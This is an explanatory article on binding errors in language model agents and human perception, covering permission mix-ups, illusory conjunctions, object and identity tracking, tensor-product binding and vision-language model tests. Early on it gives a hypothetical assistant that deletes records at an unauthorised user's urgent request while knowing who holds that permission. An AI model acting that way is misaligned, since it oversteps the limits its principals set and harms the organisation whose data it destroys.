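# How language model agents mix up the people, permissions and goals they track

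## What it means to bind an attribute to the right party

In psychology and machine learning, *binding* means linking an attribute to the thing that has it, such as a colour to a shape, a remark to its speaker or a permission to an employee. A language model agent is a large language model with tools for sending messages, editing files or running code. It needs binding as soon as it works for more than one person. It may have accurate lists of the people it serves and the permissions they hold, but still match people to the wrong permissions. Psychologists began studying this kind of mismatch in human vision in the 1970s, while the work on language models is much more recent.

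Suppose four colleagues share one assistant. Ana may read payroll, Ben may deploy code, Chloe may approve spending and Dev may delete records. Each person is an *entity*, something the assistant must keep distinct from others of its kind, and each permission is an *attribute*. The *load* is the number of entity-attribute pairs the assistant must keep track of at once, which is four in this example. If Ana were the only user, there would be nothing to mix up. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) write in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that binding arises whenever a model has to reason about two or more objects of the same kind.

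### Four failures, one of them a binding error

A *binding error*, or *swap*, is an answer that takes a real attribute from the context and gives it to the wrong entity. Suppose someone asks the assistant who may delete records. If it names Ben, who works there, but the permission belongs to someone else, it has made a binding error. If it replies that it knows of no such permission, it has forgotten an item, and if it names Erin, who does not work there, it has invented one.

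In the remaining failure, the assistant matches the permission to the right person but uses bad judgement. For example, Ben writes that the disk is nearly full and tells the assistant to delete last year's records at once. If asked, the assistant would have said that only Dev may do that, but it deletes them anyway because the message sounded urgent.

From the outside, this last case looks like a swap, since in both Ben gets records deleted that he had no right to delete. You can tell them apart by asking the assistant separately who holds the permission. The answer also matters for the repair, because a clearer table of permissions may help an assistant that confuses Ben with Dev but will do little for one that gives way to whoever sounds pressed for time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the two as different challenges: tracking who is speaking, what each user wants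 and which constraints apply, and settling conflicts, where a model without an explicit rule may favour assertive wording.

Much of the literature draws these distinctions differently. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested six methods of tool use on 60 office tasks with five models. The agents never picked the wrong tool, but with methods that did not check the target before acting, they acted on the wrong person, document or account in 24 to 26% of runs. However, many of the tasks involve an ambiguous name. If an agent is told to "email Alex" and the directory lists two Alexes, it can email the wrong one without confusing which attribute belongs to whom, because the instruction does not say which Alex is meant. In tasks with no unique answer, Babu and Indukuri count any concrete action as unsafe. Their rate therefore includes both swaps and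 guesses about who or what was meant, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents swap.

### What guessing earns

Four permissions can go to four people, one each, in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If an assistant remembers all four names and all four permissions but not who holds which, and picks one of the 24 assignments at random, it will get one person right on average. Nine of the assignments get nobody right, eight get one person right, six get two and one gets all four. Getting exactly three right is impossible, because the last permission would then go to its proper owner too.

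If an agent matches *n* permissions to *n* people at random, each person has a 1 in *n* chance of receiving the right one, so the expected number of correct matches is one, however long the list is. Expected accuracy therefore falls as the list grows, from 25% with four pairs to 10% with ten.

An assistant that remembers Ana's permission perfectly and answers "I don't know" about the other three people also scores 25%. The two assistants have opposite faults, and the guesser hands out three wrong permissions on an average run while the forgetful one hands out none. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish them, so a test has to score *item memory* (memory for the names and permissions themselves) separately from memory for the links between them.

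The right baseline depends on what information a guess uses. *Legible Failures* (2026), an experiment on binding inside language models, pairs eight nouns with eight action words from a pool of 25 in each trial. A blind guess from the whole pool is right 4% of the time, and a guess among the eight words present is right 12.5% of the time. A model could therefore score 12.5% by identifying which words are present, without tracking any of the pairings. The experiment draws new pairs on every trial so that the noun gives no hint of its partner. Tests need this precaution because, if the assistant had already read that Ana runs the payroll office, it could answer correctly about her from general knowledge, without any binding.

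Guessing can also produce answers that only look like swaps. Suppose the company's catalogue lists ten permissions, our four colleagues hold one each, and the assistant has forgotten Ben's. A random pick from the catalogue is right one time in ten, names another colleague's permission three times in ten, and names one that nobody holds six times in ten. Guessing therefore produces, on average, one apparent swap for every two answers that name an unheld permission. Only swaps beyond that number are evidence of a binding fault. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, apply the same correction to human viewers. Their displays showed two colours out of a possible four, so a guesser would name the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and an absent colour half the time.

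Scoring swaps separately from other errors can reveal differences between models with similar accuracy. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *InstaBind-Lite*, a set of 9,580 questions about photographs containing three to six objects of one kind. A typical question asks for the colour of the leftmost car. Of two commercial models, Qwen3-VL-Plus was slightly more accurate than Gemini-3.5-Flash (81.5% against 80.1%) but more prone to swapping. Half of Qwen's wrong answers described another object in the same group, compared with 29% of Gemini's.

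Xu and colleagues also found that in 77 to 85% of the swaps, depending on the model, the answer came from an object next to the right one. They interpret this as competition between neighbours, which is probably right, but the figure should be compared with chance. Most groups had only three members, so a wrong object picked at random would have been a neighbour about 60% of the time.

### Illusory conjunctions

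The idea that attributes can be separated from the things they belong to goes back to the psychologist Anne Treisman. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that the visual system registers colours, shapes and orientations separately and simultaneously across the whole scene. Joining them into objects requires focusing attention on one location at a time. Without that focus, the features are "free floating", and a person shown a red circle and a green square may see a green circle, an error Treisman called an *illusory conjunction*.

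In one of their tests, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so they could identify the target only by its combination of colour and shape. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at about 60 milliseconds for each letter scanned. When a single feature was enough, because the target was either blue or an S, each extra letter added about 3 milliseconds.

More direct evidence came from Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. They observed that assigning colours to shapes, or voices to speakers, seems immediate and automatic, and that we seldom notice a mistake. Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes one of their experiments. Viewers glimpsed three coloured letters between two black digits, reported the digits, and then said whether they had seen a target such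 as a red N. Some displays lacked the target but contained its parts, for instance a green N and a red X. Viewers wrongly reported the target on 35% of these. The rate was 22% on displays with a green N and nothing red, where only a misread colour could mislead them. Misreading does not explain the 13-point difference.

Prinzmetal found that such errors were more common when the parts belonged to the same visual group. Viewers reported a plus sign that was not there on 22% of trials when its two strokes lay in the same row of circles, and on 15% when the strokes were equally far apart but in different rows.

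Treisman's explanation has held up less well than the effect itself. Henderson and McClelland at first failed several times to produce illusory conjunctions under the conditions the theory prescribes, and succeeded only when they strictly replicated an older experiment. They attribute many published cases to crowding, the interference between closely spaced shapes in peripheral vision. For objects farther apart, they found that the position of the letter whose colour intruded hardly mattered, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that features mix inside a shared spotlight of attention. Swaps also occur in memory, which crowding doesn't explain. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention* reports that people who try to reproduce the tilt of one remembered item sometimes give the tilt of another. People show a related limit when they follow several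 moving objects and must say which is which.

### Why adding vectors loses the pairing

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used the same difficulty to question whether neural networks could model thought at all. They considered a network that represents a belief as a set of active features. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would switch on features for John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating and Sally as patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would switch on the same six, so the network would represent both beliefs identically. One could add a feature for each combination, such as "agent of loving Mary", but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could be wired up to run an ordinary symbol-processing program,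 but argued that it would then not be an alternative to symbol processing.

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) began a reply to this attack. Networks had traditionally represented "this and that" by adding two patterns of activity. With only Ana and Ben, for example, Ana could be (1, 0, 0, 0), Ben (0, 1, 0, 0), payroll (0, 0, 1, 0) and deployment (0, 0, 0, 1). Ana with payroll is then (1, 0, 1, 0), Ben with deployment is (0, 1, 0, 1), and the two add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). Swapping the permissions gives the same sum, so the sum doesn't show who has which permission.

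Smolensky's remedy is to multiply before adding. Give each person a short vector, Ana (1, 0) and Ben (0, 1), and each permission one too, payroll (1, 0) and deployment (0, 1). The *tensor product* of a person and a permission consists of every entry of the one times every entry of the other. With two entries each, that makes four numbers, and these now differ between the two arrangements:

| Who holds what | Vectors added | Tensor products added |
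|---|---|---|
| Ana payroll, Ben deployment | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Ana deployment, Ben payroll | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

To look up Ana's permission, the network multiplies the stored pattern by Ana's vector, and payroll comes back.

The people's vectors can also overlap. If Ben's were (0.6, 0.8), the same lookup would return payroll at full strength plus deployment at 0.6, a weak version of a swap. A better-chosen readout vector would return payroll alone, provided the people's vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of 50 entries can meet that condition for at most 50 people. Beyond that, the representation "saturates gracefully", in Smolensky's phrase, meaning that retrieval gets gradually worse. Smolensky showed that a network can hold pairings this way, but not that any trained network does. Experiments are needed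 to find out how today's language models look up an attribute.

### Inside the model and around it

A language model reads text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Its *context window* is the longest run of tokens it can process at once. The assistant learns about Ana's permission from text in that window, so it has to match the permission to Ana as it reads, whereas a fact such as the capital of France can be stored in the model's trained weights.

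The models are transformers, which process tokens in a stack of layers. *Attention* is the step in which the model, at one token, draws information from other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. This differs from human attention in Treisman's account, which visits one location after another. Models that read images process all the patches of a picture in parallel, with no explicit step that selects a location, and *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that they may make illusory conjunctions for that reason.

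For each token, the model carries a vector called the *residual stream* from layer to layer, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers examine this vector with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read off one piece of information, such as which permission goes with the name at that token. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) points out that the model may not use it.

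An *interchange intervention* tests for use. Feng and Steinhardt's version has four steps, which carry over to the running example:

1. Run the model on a text in which Ana may read payroll and Ben may deploy code, and record its internal vectors.
2. Run it on a second text, in which Chloe may approve spending and Dev may delete records.
3. Take the vectors at Chloe's permission and put them in place of those at Ana's, leaving everything else in the first run as it was.
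4. Ask what Ana may do.

If the model now says that Ana may approve spending, and still answers correctly about Ben, the transplanted vectors control which permission Ana gets.

A *principal* is a person whose instructions the agent should act on, with a certain level of authority. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are principals, but the sender of an email that the assistant opens is not. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model, which formats messages, stores memory and runs the tools. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents with several users, gives each user a fixed profile containing a rank in the organisation and a private store of records and credentials. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, uses the name "principal and role binding" for safeguards that tie a user's identity and authority to structured permission records. With such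 a record, the model no longer has to keep track of the fact that Dev is the one who may delete. The system still has to establish that Dev sent the deletion request, a task known as *speaker attribution*. If it opens Dev's record for a message that Ben wrote, it still confuses the two users, but at a different step.

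## How many moving things people can follow, and how many they can still name

Psychologists use moving objects to test whether people can keep track of a set of targets, and whether they also remember which target is which. In *multiple object tracking*, a person watches a screen showing, for example, eight identical discs. Four flash to mark them as targets, then all eight look alike again and move around for several seconds. When they stop, the person points out the four targets, which is only possible by having followed them the whole way. In *multiple identity tracking*, each target also has a name or a number, and the person has to say where a particular one has gone. Similarly, an assistant might know which four people it works for without knowing which of them are allowed to delete records.

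### Following without naming

In the original experiment, reported in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) showed seven students ten white crosses. Between one and five of them flashed at the start to mark them as targets. All the crosses then moved, changing speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds, while the students kept their eyes on a square in the centre. At some point a solid square briefly replaced one of the crosses, and the students had to press a key if and only if that cross was a target. With five targets, they caught 85.6% of the target flashes. If they missed flashes only on targets they had lost, they were tracking about 4.3 of the five.

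Pylyshyn and Storm then asked whether a single moving focus of attention could do this. It would visit each position on a stored list of the targets' last known positions, take the nearest object to be the target, and update the list with that object's current position. This method fails when a target has moved so far since the last visit that another object is nearer to its old position. The second experiment made such failures likely. Four targets and four other objects moved at an average of 7.6 degrees of visual angle per second (a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length), and each target always had another object within 1.5 degrees of it. Visiting all four targets meant covering about 34 degrees, which would take about 136 milliseconds at the fastest speed of attention in the literature, 4 milliseconds per degree. In that time, a typical target would move about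 one degree.

Pylyshyn and Storm ran this method on the displays their observers had seen and concluded that its accuracy would not exceed about 40%, even under favourable assumptions. The observers scored 87%. This result rules out one serial method, but perhaps not all of them. Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, object that the simulated focus moves through every point between two targets, whereas later evidence suggests that attention jumps.

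Pylyshyn's explanation was that early vision has a small stock of pointers, or *visual indexes*, which attach to objects and stay attached as the objects move. They work like fingers resting on the targets, so at the end of a trial the observer only has to check where the fingers are. An index can follow one cross among ten identical ones because it doesn't need a description of its object.

If an index stays with one object, a label given to that object at the start should still be available at the end. Pylyshyn (2004), in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, tested this by giving each target an identifier, such as a number or a starting location. People were poor at recalling the identifiers of targets they had tracked successfully. Ayare and Srivastava report that in ten-second trials, people found 70% of the targets but correctly labelled only 30%. That is still better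 than chance, since with four targets, someone who found 70% of them and labelled them at random would get about 17.5% right.

Pylyshyn also found that people tended to lose track of which object was which when objects came close together, and more often when two targets met than when a target met a nontarget. The older experiments could not have detected mix-ups between targets, because people only had to pick out the targets, not say which was which.

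### Eight animals and twenty cactuses

Pylyshyn's numbers disappeared before the discs began to move, so people had to remember the numbers while following the discs, and a wrong answer could come from a forgotten number. *Tracking unique objects* (Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues, 2007) avoided this problem by using cartoon animals that stayed visible as they moved. Each trial showed eight different animals in front of a grid of 20 cactuses, and four blinked to mark them as targets. Every 1.3 seconds each animal moved to a new cactus. After 10 to 15 moves, the cactuses came to the front and hid all the animals. Observers did not know which move would be the last, so they could not wait until just before the end to look for the targets.

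Observers then had to either click on all the cactuses that hid targets or find one named animal, such as the zebra. Lucky guesses raise scores more in one task than in the other, so Horowitz and colleagues converted both scores into *k*, the number of animals a person had actually tracked. In their formulas, *t* is the number of targets and *a* is the number of cactuses.

For finding all the targets, the expected number of correct clicks is

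P = k + (t − k)² / (a − k)

The observer clicks correctly on the *k* tracked targets and guesses with the other *t − k* clicks. The remaining *a − k* cactuses hide *t − k* targets, so each guess has a (*t − k*)/(*a − k*) chance of success. Multiplying that chance by the number of guesses gives the second term. Solving for *k* gives (aP − t²)/(a + P − 2t). An observer who finds three of the four targets among 20 cactuses has a *k* of (60 − 16)/(20 + 3 − 8), or about 2.9. Guessing adds little because most of the cactuses hide no target.

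For finding a named animal, the probability of a correct click is

p = k/t + (1 − k/t) / (a − k)

The observer tracked the named animal with probability *k/t*, and in that case answers correctly. Otherwise, the observer rules out the *k* cactuses hiding animals whose locations they know and guesses among the rest. If *k* is 1.6, the chance of a correct answer is 0.40 + 0.60/18.4, or 43%.

In the first experiment, the eight observers had an average capacity (*k*) of 2.9 when they had to find all the targets but only 1.6 when they had to find a named one. The gap appeared in every later experiment that tested both. Across the experiments with four targets, capacity ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 for finding them all and from 1.4 to 2.6 for finding one by name. The table gives Horowitz and colleagues' results for five experiments. Its last four columns show where people clicked when asked for a named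 animal.

| Experiment | *k*, all targets | *k*, named target | Correct | Another target | Nontarget | Empty cactus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: new animals each trial | 2.9 | 1.6 | 44% | 14% | 16% | 26% |
| 2: same animals throughout | 3.4 | 2.1 | 56% | 18% | 10% | 16% |
| 3: less predictable duration | 3.4 | 2.6 | 68% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| 4: the two questions mixed | 3.4 | 2.2 | 58% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
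| 7: all eight animals are targets | 5.8 | 2.6 | 33% | 39% | none present | 28% |

Several of these experiments test simple explanations of the gap. In the first, people might have been confused because an animal could be a target on one trial and a nontarget on the next. The second kept the same four targets throughout a block of trials, and the gap remained about 1.3 animals. The third tested whether names fade with time, which would make the gap smaller on short trials. Trials could end after 6.7 seconds or run to 20, and capacity did not fall reliably with duration. Any fading must therefore have been over within the first six or seven seconds.

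People who know they will have to name targets may spend effort on the names and follow fewer animals. To control for this, the two questions in the fourth experiment came in random order, and observers heard the question only after the animals had disappeared, so they had to prepare for both. The results were nearly the same as in the second experiment.

### Where the wrong clicks went

*k* could be lower for names because people swap targets or because they lose them. Clicks on other targets help distinguish the two, most of all in the fourth experiment.

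When those observers looked for all the targets, they found 3.39 of the four, or 85%. When they looked for a named one, 58% of their clicks were correct and another 25% landed on a different target. Together, 83% of the clicks landed on a target, almost the same share as before, so nearly all of the difference between the two questions came from clicks on the wrong target. If the wrong answers had been scattered over the other 19 cactuses, only about 7% of all clicks would have landed on another target. This looks like a binding failure, in which people mostly remember where the targets are but mix up their names.

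The first experiment is less clear. Only 58% of clicks fell on any target, whereas people found 77% of the targets when asked the other question. Wrong clicks fell on nontargets and other targets at about the rates expected from guessing among the hidden animals. Much of the gap seems to come from people losing track of places as well as names. This may be because they had to look away from the cactuses to read the question, which had harmed performance in Horowitz and colleagues' pilot tests of the mixed design. In the fourth experiment, a recorded voice asked the question instead.

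The formula for named targets may also overestimate *k*. It assumes that someone who doesn't know where the zebra is will guess among all the cactuses not already ruled out. But an observer who knows the four hiding places, and has forgotten only which animal is in which, will guess among those four. With no bindings at all, this observer would be right 25% of the time, and the formula would give a *k* of about 0.8. If the observers in the fourth experiment knew all four places, their 58% would correspond to only 1.3 firmly bound animals, plus an average of one correct match by luck. Since they knew most of the places but not all, the true figure is probably between 1.3 and the published 2.2.

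People could follow more targets when every object looked different. In the fifth experiment, where observers only had to find all the targets, they tracked 3.1 animals when all eight were different and 2.5 when all eight were identical. The advantage disappeared when each target had an identical twin among the nontargets, and observers tracked only 2.3. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that an observer who loses the zebra can find it again by searching for a zebra, which works only if there is no other zebra. Makovski and Jiang (2009), in *Feature binding in attentive tracking of distinct objects*, found much the same with moving digits. Tracking improved when all eight differed in colour, in digit or in both. It did not improve when each had a unique combination of colour and digit but targets shared individual colours or digits with nontargets. People can therefore use an object's appearance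 to avoid losing it without reliably knowing which target is where.

### Why names go before places

According to the visual-index theory, people can track only as many targets as they have indexes, which Pylyshyn put at four or five. Each target gets its own index until they run out, so following two targets should be no harder than following one. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track*, tested this prediction by letting people set the speed. Observers saw 16 moving circles, one to eight of them targets, and raised the speed until they could only just follow all the targets for about five seconds. If each target had its own independent index, the highest speed people could follow should have stayed the same up to about four targets and then dropped.

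The top speed that observers chose for tracking fell with every target added. It fell by 30% from one target to two, and there was no sudden drop at four. People could follow as many as eight targets at slow speeds but only one at the highest speeds. Alvarez and Franconeri then tested each observer at the speeds that observer had chosen, by turning one circle red and asking whether it was a target. The average score was 94% and did not vary reliably with the number of targets. Blind guesses would be right half the time, so 94% corresponds to tracking roughly seven of every eight targets.

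They concluded that tracking draws on a resource that people can divide unevenly among targets. A fast target may need all of it, whereas a slow one needs only a little. People could follow one target at high speed without error, so the display cannot be the obstacle at that speed. These results are good evidence against a fixed number of slots as the main limit, but they are not direct evidence about names, because nobody had to remember any in this experiment.

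Horowitz and colleagues considered several explanations for why people can keep track of fewer names than positions. One was that two systems work in parallel, a larger one that records only positions and a smaller one that records which object is at which position. Their best evidence for this is the seventh experiment, in which all eight animals were targets. With no nontargets, capacity for finding targets rose from about 3.4 to 5.8, while capacity for finding a named one stayed at 2.6. (By the formula, the published 33% correct gives nearer 2.3, but the gap is wide either way.) Part of the rise must be a ceiling effect, because nobody can track more than four targets when there are only four. But that cannot explain all of it, because trials on which people tracked fewer than four also became rarer.

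They did not treat this as proof of two systems. A single system might have two places with enough detail to hold a name and two that hold only a position. Or it might hold a name for every target, but less precisely than it holds the position. Their sixth experiment shows how hard it is to decide. When each target had an identical twin, capacity fell by 1.2 animals when observers looked for all the targets and by 0.7 when they looked for a named one. The two losses were about equal in proportion, because the second capacity was smaller to begin with, so the difference between them is weak evidence for two systems.

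Oksama and Hyona (2008) offer a more detailed mechanism in *Dynamic binding of identity and location information*. In their model, MOMIT, attention moves from target to target and renews the link between each one's identity and its location, so only the currently attended target has an up-to-date link. *The Predictive utility of the model of multiple identity tracking*, which applies the model to air traffic controllers, explains that a viewer can take in the locations of four or five objects in parallel but has to identify them one at a time. While the viewer identifies one object, the error in each other object's recorded location grows with that object's speed and the time since its last renewal.

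To see how this could produce swaps, suppose attention spends 100 milliseconds on each target in turn and the targets move at 8 degrees per second. With four targets, the one that has waited longest was last renewed 300 milliseconds ago and may be 2.4 degrees from its recorded place. With eight targets, the wait is 700 milliseconds and the distance up to 5.6 degrees. If another target is now closer to the recorded place, attention may land on it and give it the wrong name. Pylyshyn and Storm had rejected a similar account of how people follow targets, but Oksama and Hyona use this one to explain how people keep track of names, which they do much less well. In their five experiments, accuracy fell as the number and speed of the targets increased, and it also depended on how familiar the objects were.

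Eye movements offer some support for the serial account. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people look from target to target more when they have to remember identities than when they only need to follow the targets as a set. When they have to remember identities, they also do this more often if the objects move faster. But the serial account is probably incomplete. Two of its proponents helped to revise it in *Model of Multiple Identity Tracking (MOMIT) 2.0* (Li, Oksama and Hyona, 2019), after finding that people looked more at individual targets when these were faces, and more at the gaps between them when they differed only in colour. In the revised model, tracking looks serial when telling the targets apart takes fine detail, and closer to parallel when it does not.

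### Do names and places compete?

If separate systems handle places and names, remembering names should not make people worse at finding the targets. It did not in the experiments by Horowitz and colleagues, where observers who had to be ready for either question tracked 3.4 animals, the same number as observers who knew they would only have to find all the targets. But the two groups were mostly different people, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

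Jiang and colleagues draw on later experiments in which having to name targets sometimes made people worse at locating them. Observers watched eight cartoon animals, four of them targets, and then either clicked on the four in any order or clicked on each as the experimenters named it. Clicking on one target when asked for another, such as the gorilla for the kangaroo, counted as a correct location but a wrong name, so the same clicks gave a score for each. Having to name the targets didn't affect how well people located them when the animals stood still or moved slowly, but it made them worse at the two higher speeds, 13.7 and 20.6 degrees per second. A second experiment varied the number of targets at a fixed speed and found that naming made people worse at locating four targets, but not two or three.

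When the experimenters told people to put locations first, having to name targets no longer made people worse at locating them, but they named fewer targets correctly. Two fully separate systems would not show this trade-off, so the result suggests that places and names share a resource, that a name uses more of it than a place, and that an easy task leaves enough for both. The result doesn't show why a name uses more. One plausible reason is that people renew the links between names and targets one at a time, and attention spent on one link is not available for the other targets.

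Experiments by Ayare and Srivastava make the index theory harder to defend. In the first, 13 people followed one to eight numbered targets among 14 identical circles for five seconds. With four or more targets, people labelled them less accurately than they tracked them. Near-collisions might have caused this by making an index slip from one object to another, so the second experiment kept all objects at least 4 degrees apart. It moved them like the cups in a shell game, at speeds each of the 12 participants had earlier managed without losing a target. Even on trials where people found every target, they mislabelled 5.8% of targets when there were two, 15.4% when there were three and 20% when there were four.

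Each display in this design had only one nontarget, so a person could find all four targets by following that object and choosing the rest. A perfect score for finding the targets therefore does not guarantee that people followed each of them. Pylyshyn and Storm had avoided this shortcut by never using more targets than nontargets. But most of the participants' labels were right, which they could hardly have managed by watching only the nontarget. The errors still show that people can lose track of which target is which without near-collisions.

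### Swaps when nothing moves

With moving displays, it is somewhat unclear whether people forgot an object's identity or never properly registered it. *Forgetting What Was Where* (Pertzov, Dong and colleagues, 2012) used still displays. In its first experiment, 26 adults saw one to five pictures of everyday objects, with one second of viewing time per picture. After a one-second blank screen, the pictures reappeared in new positions, and participants had to drag each one back to where it had been.

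People could put a picture anywhere, so an error could be a near miss, a random placement or a swap. Pertzov and colleagues counted a swap when someone put a picture within 5 degrees of another picture's original position. The original positions were at least 10 degrees apart. As the number of pictures rose from two to five, correct placements fell from 86% to 52% and swaps rose from 2% to 14%. With five pictures, the remaining 34% of placements were not near any picture's original position.

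Pertzov and colleagues estimated how many of these swaps would happen by chance by keeping the size of each error but randomising its direction. Real placements landed near other pictures' positions more often than the randomised ones, especially with four or five pictures. People still remembered the pictures themselves, and when 16 of the participants had to pick the picture they had seen from a pair, they were right more than 96% of the time.

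The second experiment varied the delay. Twelve people saw four pictures and, after one or four seconds, picked out one they had seen and then put it back in its place. With the longer delay, swaps rose from 9% to 12% and correct placements fell from 76% to 68%. The participants could not tell beforehand how long the wait would be, so they must have looked at the pictures in the same way in both conditions, and the extra swaps must have arisen in memory. They picked out the right picture 95% of the time. Because they chose between two pictures, guesses should have been right about as often as wrong, so about 5% of trials should be correct guesses. If the picture then went in another picture's place in three quarters of those trials, guessing would explain swaps in just under 4% of all trials, well below the rates Pertzov and colleagues observed. In a third experiment, which used abstract fractal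 images that are hard to put into words, swaps rose similarly, from 10% to 14%.

They concluded that forgetting often breaks the link between an object and its place while leaving both in memory. But a person can also give a swapped answer without having lost any link. McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022), in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*, argue that swaps happen because people imprecisely remember the feature they are asked about. Suppose someone sees a line tilted at 40 degrees on the left and one tilted at 60 degrees on the right, but remembers them as 30 and 45 degrees. Asked where the 40-degree line was, the person looks for the closest match in memory and answers "on the right", even though they still remember which line was on which side.

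To test this, McMaster and colleagues showed ten people six ellipses at different positions and tilts. They made the tilt harder to remember by making the ellipses rounder. On some trials they marked a position and asked for the tilt, to measure how imprecisely each person remembered tilt. On others they showed a tilt and asked for the position. Rounder ellipses led to more swaps, and a simulation based only on the measured imprecision predicted how many, without assuming any broken links. A second experiment with directions of motion gave the same result. The researchers also argue that swaps are not just guesses in which people name another remembered item after forgetting the right one, because such guesses would not depend on the cue's precision in this way.

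Imprecise memory for the cue is a less certain explanation for the swaps that Pertzov and colleagues found. People are much less likely to confuse a ball with a butterfly than to confuse two similar tilts, so imprecise memory seems an unlikely cause of the errors with everyday objects. It is a more plausible cause of the errors with fractals. The recognition test does not quite settle the question, because people had to tell a picture they had seen from one they had not, rather than tell apart two pictures from the same display.

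*Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* (2026) describes the relation between swaps and binding as still controversial. It cites one study in which researchers could reconstruct, from people's memory signals, the location they wrongly reported but not the one they should have reported. That suggests that people making a swap are holding the wrong item in mind rather than guessing. *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory* (2026) separates two patterns that researchers often count together. In a symmetric swap, two objects exchange features, so the red one gets the blue one's place and vice versa. In a one-sided misattribution, a person has forgotten one object's feature and fills the gap with another's. Researchers can tell the two apart only by asking about every object, because a single question produces the same wrong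 answer in both cases.

### Three or four places, one or two names

About four tracked objects is still a rule of thumb for typical displays. In the review *Attending to Moving Objects*, Holcombe (2023) stresses that the limit varies with the display and that each half of the visual field has its own limit. Holcombe also concludes that people can keep positions up to date for more objects than they can features such as colour and shape. For future experiments, Holcombe recommends keeping high-level reasoning from contaminating tracking tasks, since people can work out where a target must be without tracking it.

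Jiang and colleagues use the same literature to advise designers of animated charts. They put the limit at three or four objects when viewers follow them as a set, and at one or two when viewers must also keep track of each object's identity. The lower figure rests partly on the cactus experiments. Jiang and colleagues describe their advice as a well-informed hypothesis that still needs testing on real charts. One of their examples is an animated plot that shows each country as a dot and displays its name only when the viewer points at it. Because viewers have to remember which dot is which country, Jiang and colleagues recommend highlighting the dots that matter, leaving a trace of each path or moving the dots in stages.

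## Vision-language models given the human tests

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so researchers can give it nearly the same displays that psychologists show to people. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, did this with GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, then among the strongest models available. They asked whether models fail on the displays that people get wrong when rushed, and whether binding explains both kinds of failure. Newer models score higher, but researchers still use the tasks and the explanation.

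### Search, counting and description

The first task was a version of Treisman's visual search, with 4 to 50 distractors (objects other than the target). In the easy condition, the models had to say whether a display of red circles also contained a green one. All four answered perfectly, however many circles there were. In the hard condition, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) later found the same contrast in GPT-4o with other displays.

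People with enough time rarely make mistakes in such searches and only take longer, so Campbell and colleagues compare the models with people who have to answer quickly. The comparison is loose because the models were instructed to describe every shape before answering. The models still made mistakes, even though this gave them a chance to go through the objects one at a time.

In the second task, the models counted 1 to 20 objects. They were accurate up to about five, close to the limit for people counting at a glance, and much worse from six upwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Swapping colours or shapes between identical objects wouldn't change the count, so such swaps can't explain these errors. The errors suggest that the models had trouble keeping similar objects separate, which they must do before they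 can bind anything to them.

The third task comes closest to measuring binding. The models listed the colour and shape of every object in a scene, with 10 to 15 objects in the flat version. Campbell and colleagues counted the *feature triplets* in each scene, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and someone who mixes up their features may report a yellow X. Errors rose with the number of objects and the number of triplets. But the score counted every correction a description needed, including those for omissions and inventions, so it doesn't show what share of the errors were swaps.

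Campbell and colleagues also varied how many objects appeared in each image. GPT-4v listed all the features of six objects correctly in 85% of trials when they appeared in one image, and in every trial when they were split into three images of two objects each. This fits the idea that objects interfere with one another, although the separate images may also have shown each pair more clearly.

### Why shared codes interfere

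The explanation comes from *No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and Cohen. The title refers to the psychologist George Miller, who noticed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind and can tell apart about as many tones, but thought the similarity was a coincidence. Frankland and colleagues argue that both limits are a consequence of being able to generalise.

A mind or a network could have a separate code for every combination of features, one for red squares, another for red circles and so on. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would need 100 codes and would have to learn each from experience. If it instead has one code for each colour and one for each shape, it needs only 20, and whatever it learns about red also applies to red shapes it has never seen. Such codes are *compositional*. Their drawback appears when several objects are present at once, because the objects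 share the same codes.

Frankland, Webb and colleagues add in a revised *No Coincidence, George* that similar features, such as red and orange, have overlapping codes, and that the resulting confusion grows with the number of items. They say the system can reduce this confusion by learning separate codes for combinations it meets often, which takes practice, or by processing fewer objects at a time. If it does neither, it will make swaps.

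For example, a system looking for a green L might be unable to separate the objects and register only how many green things and how many Ls there are.

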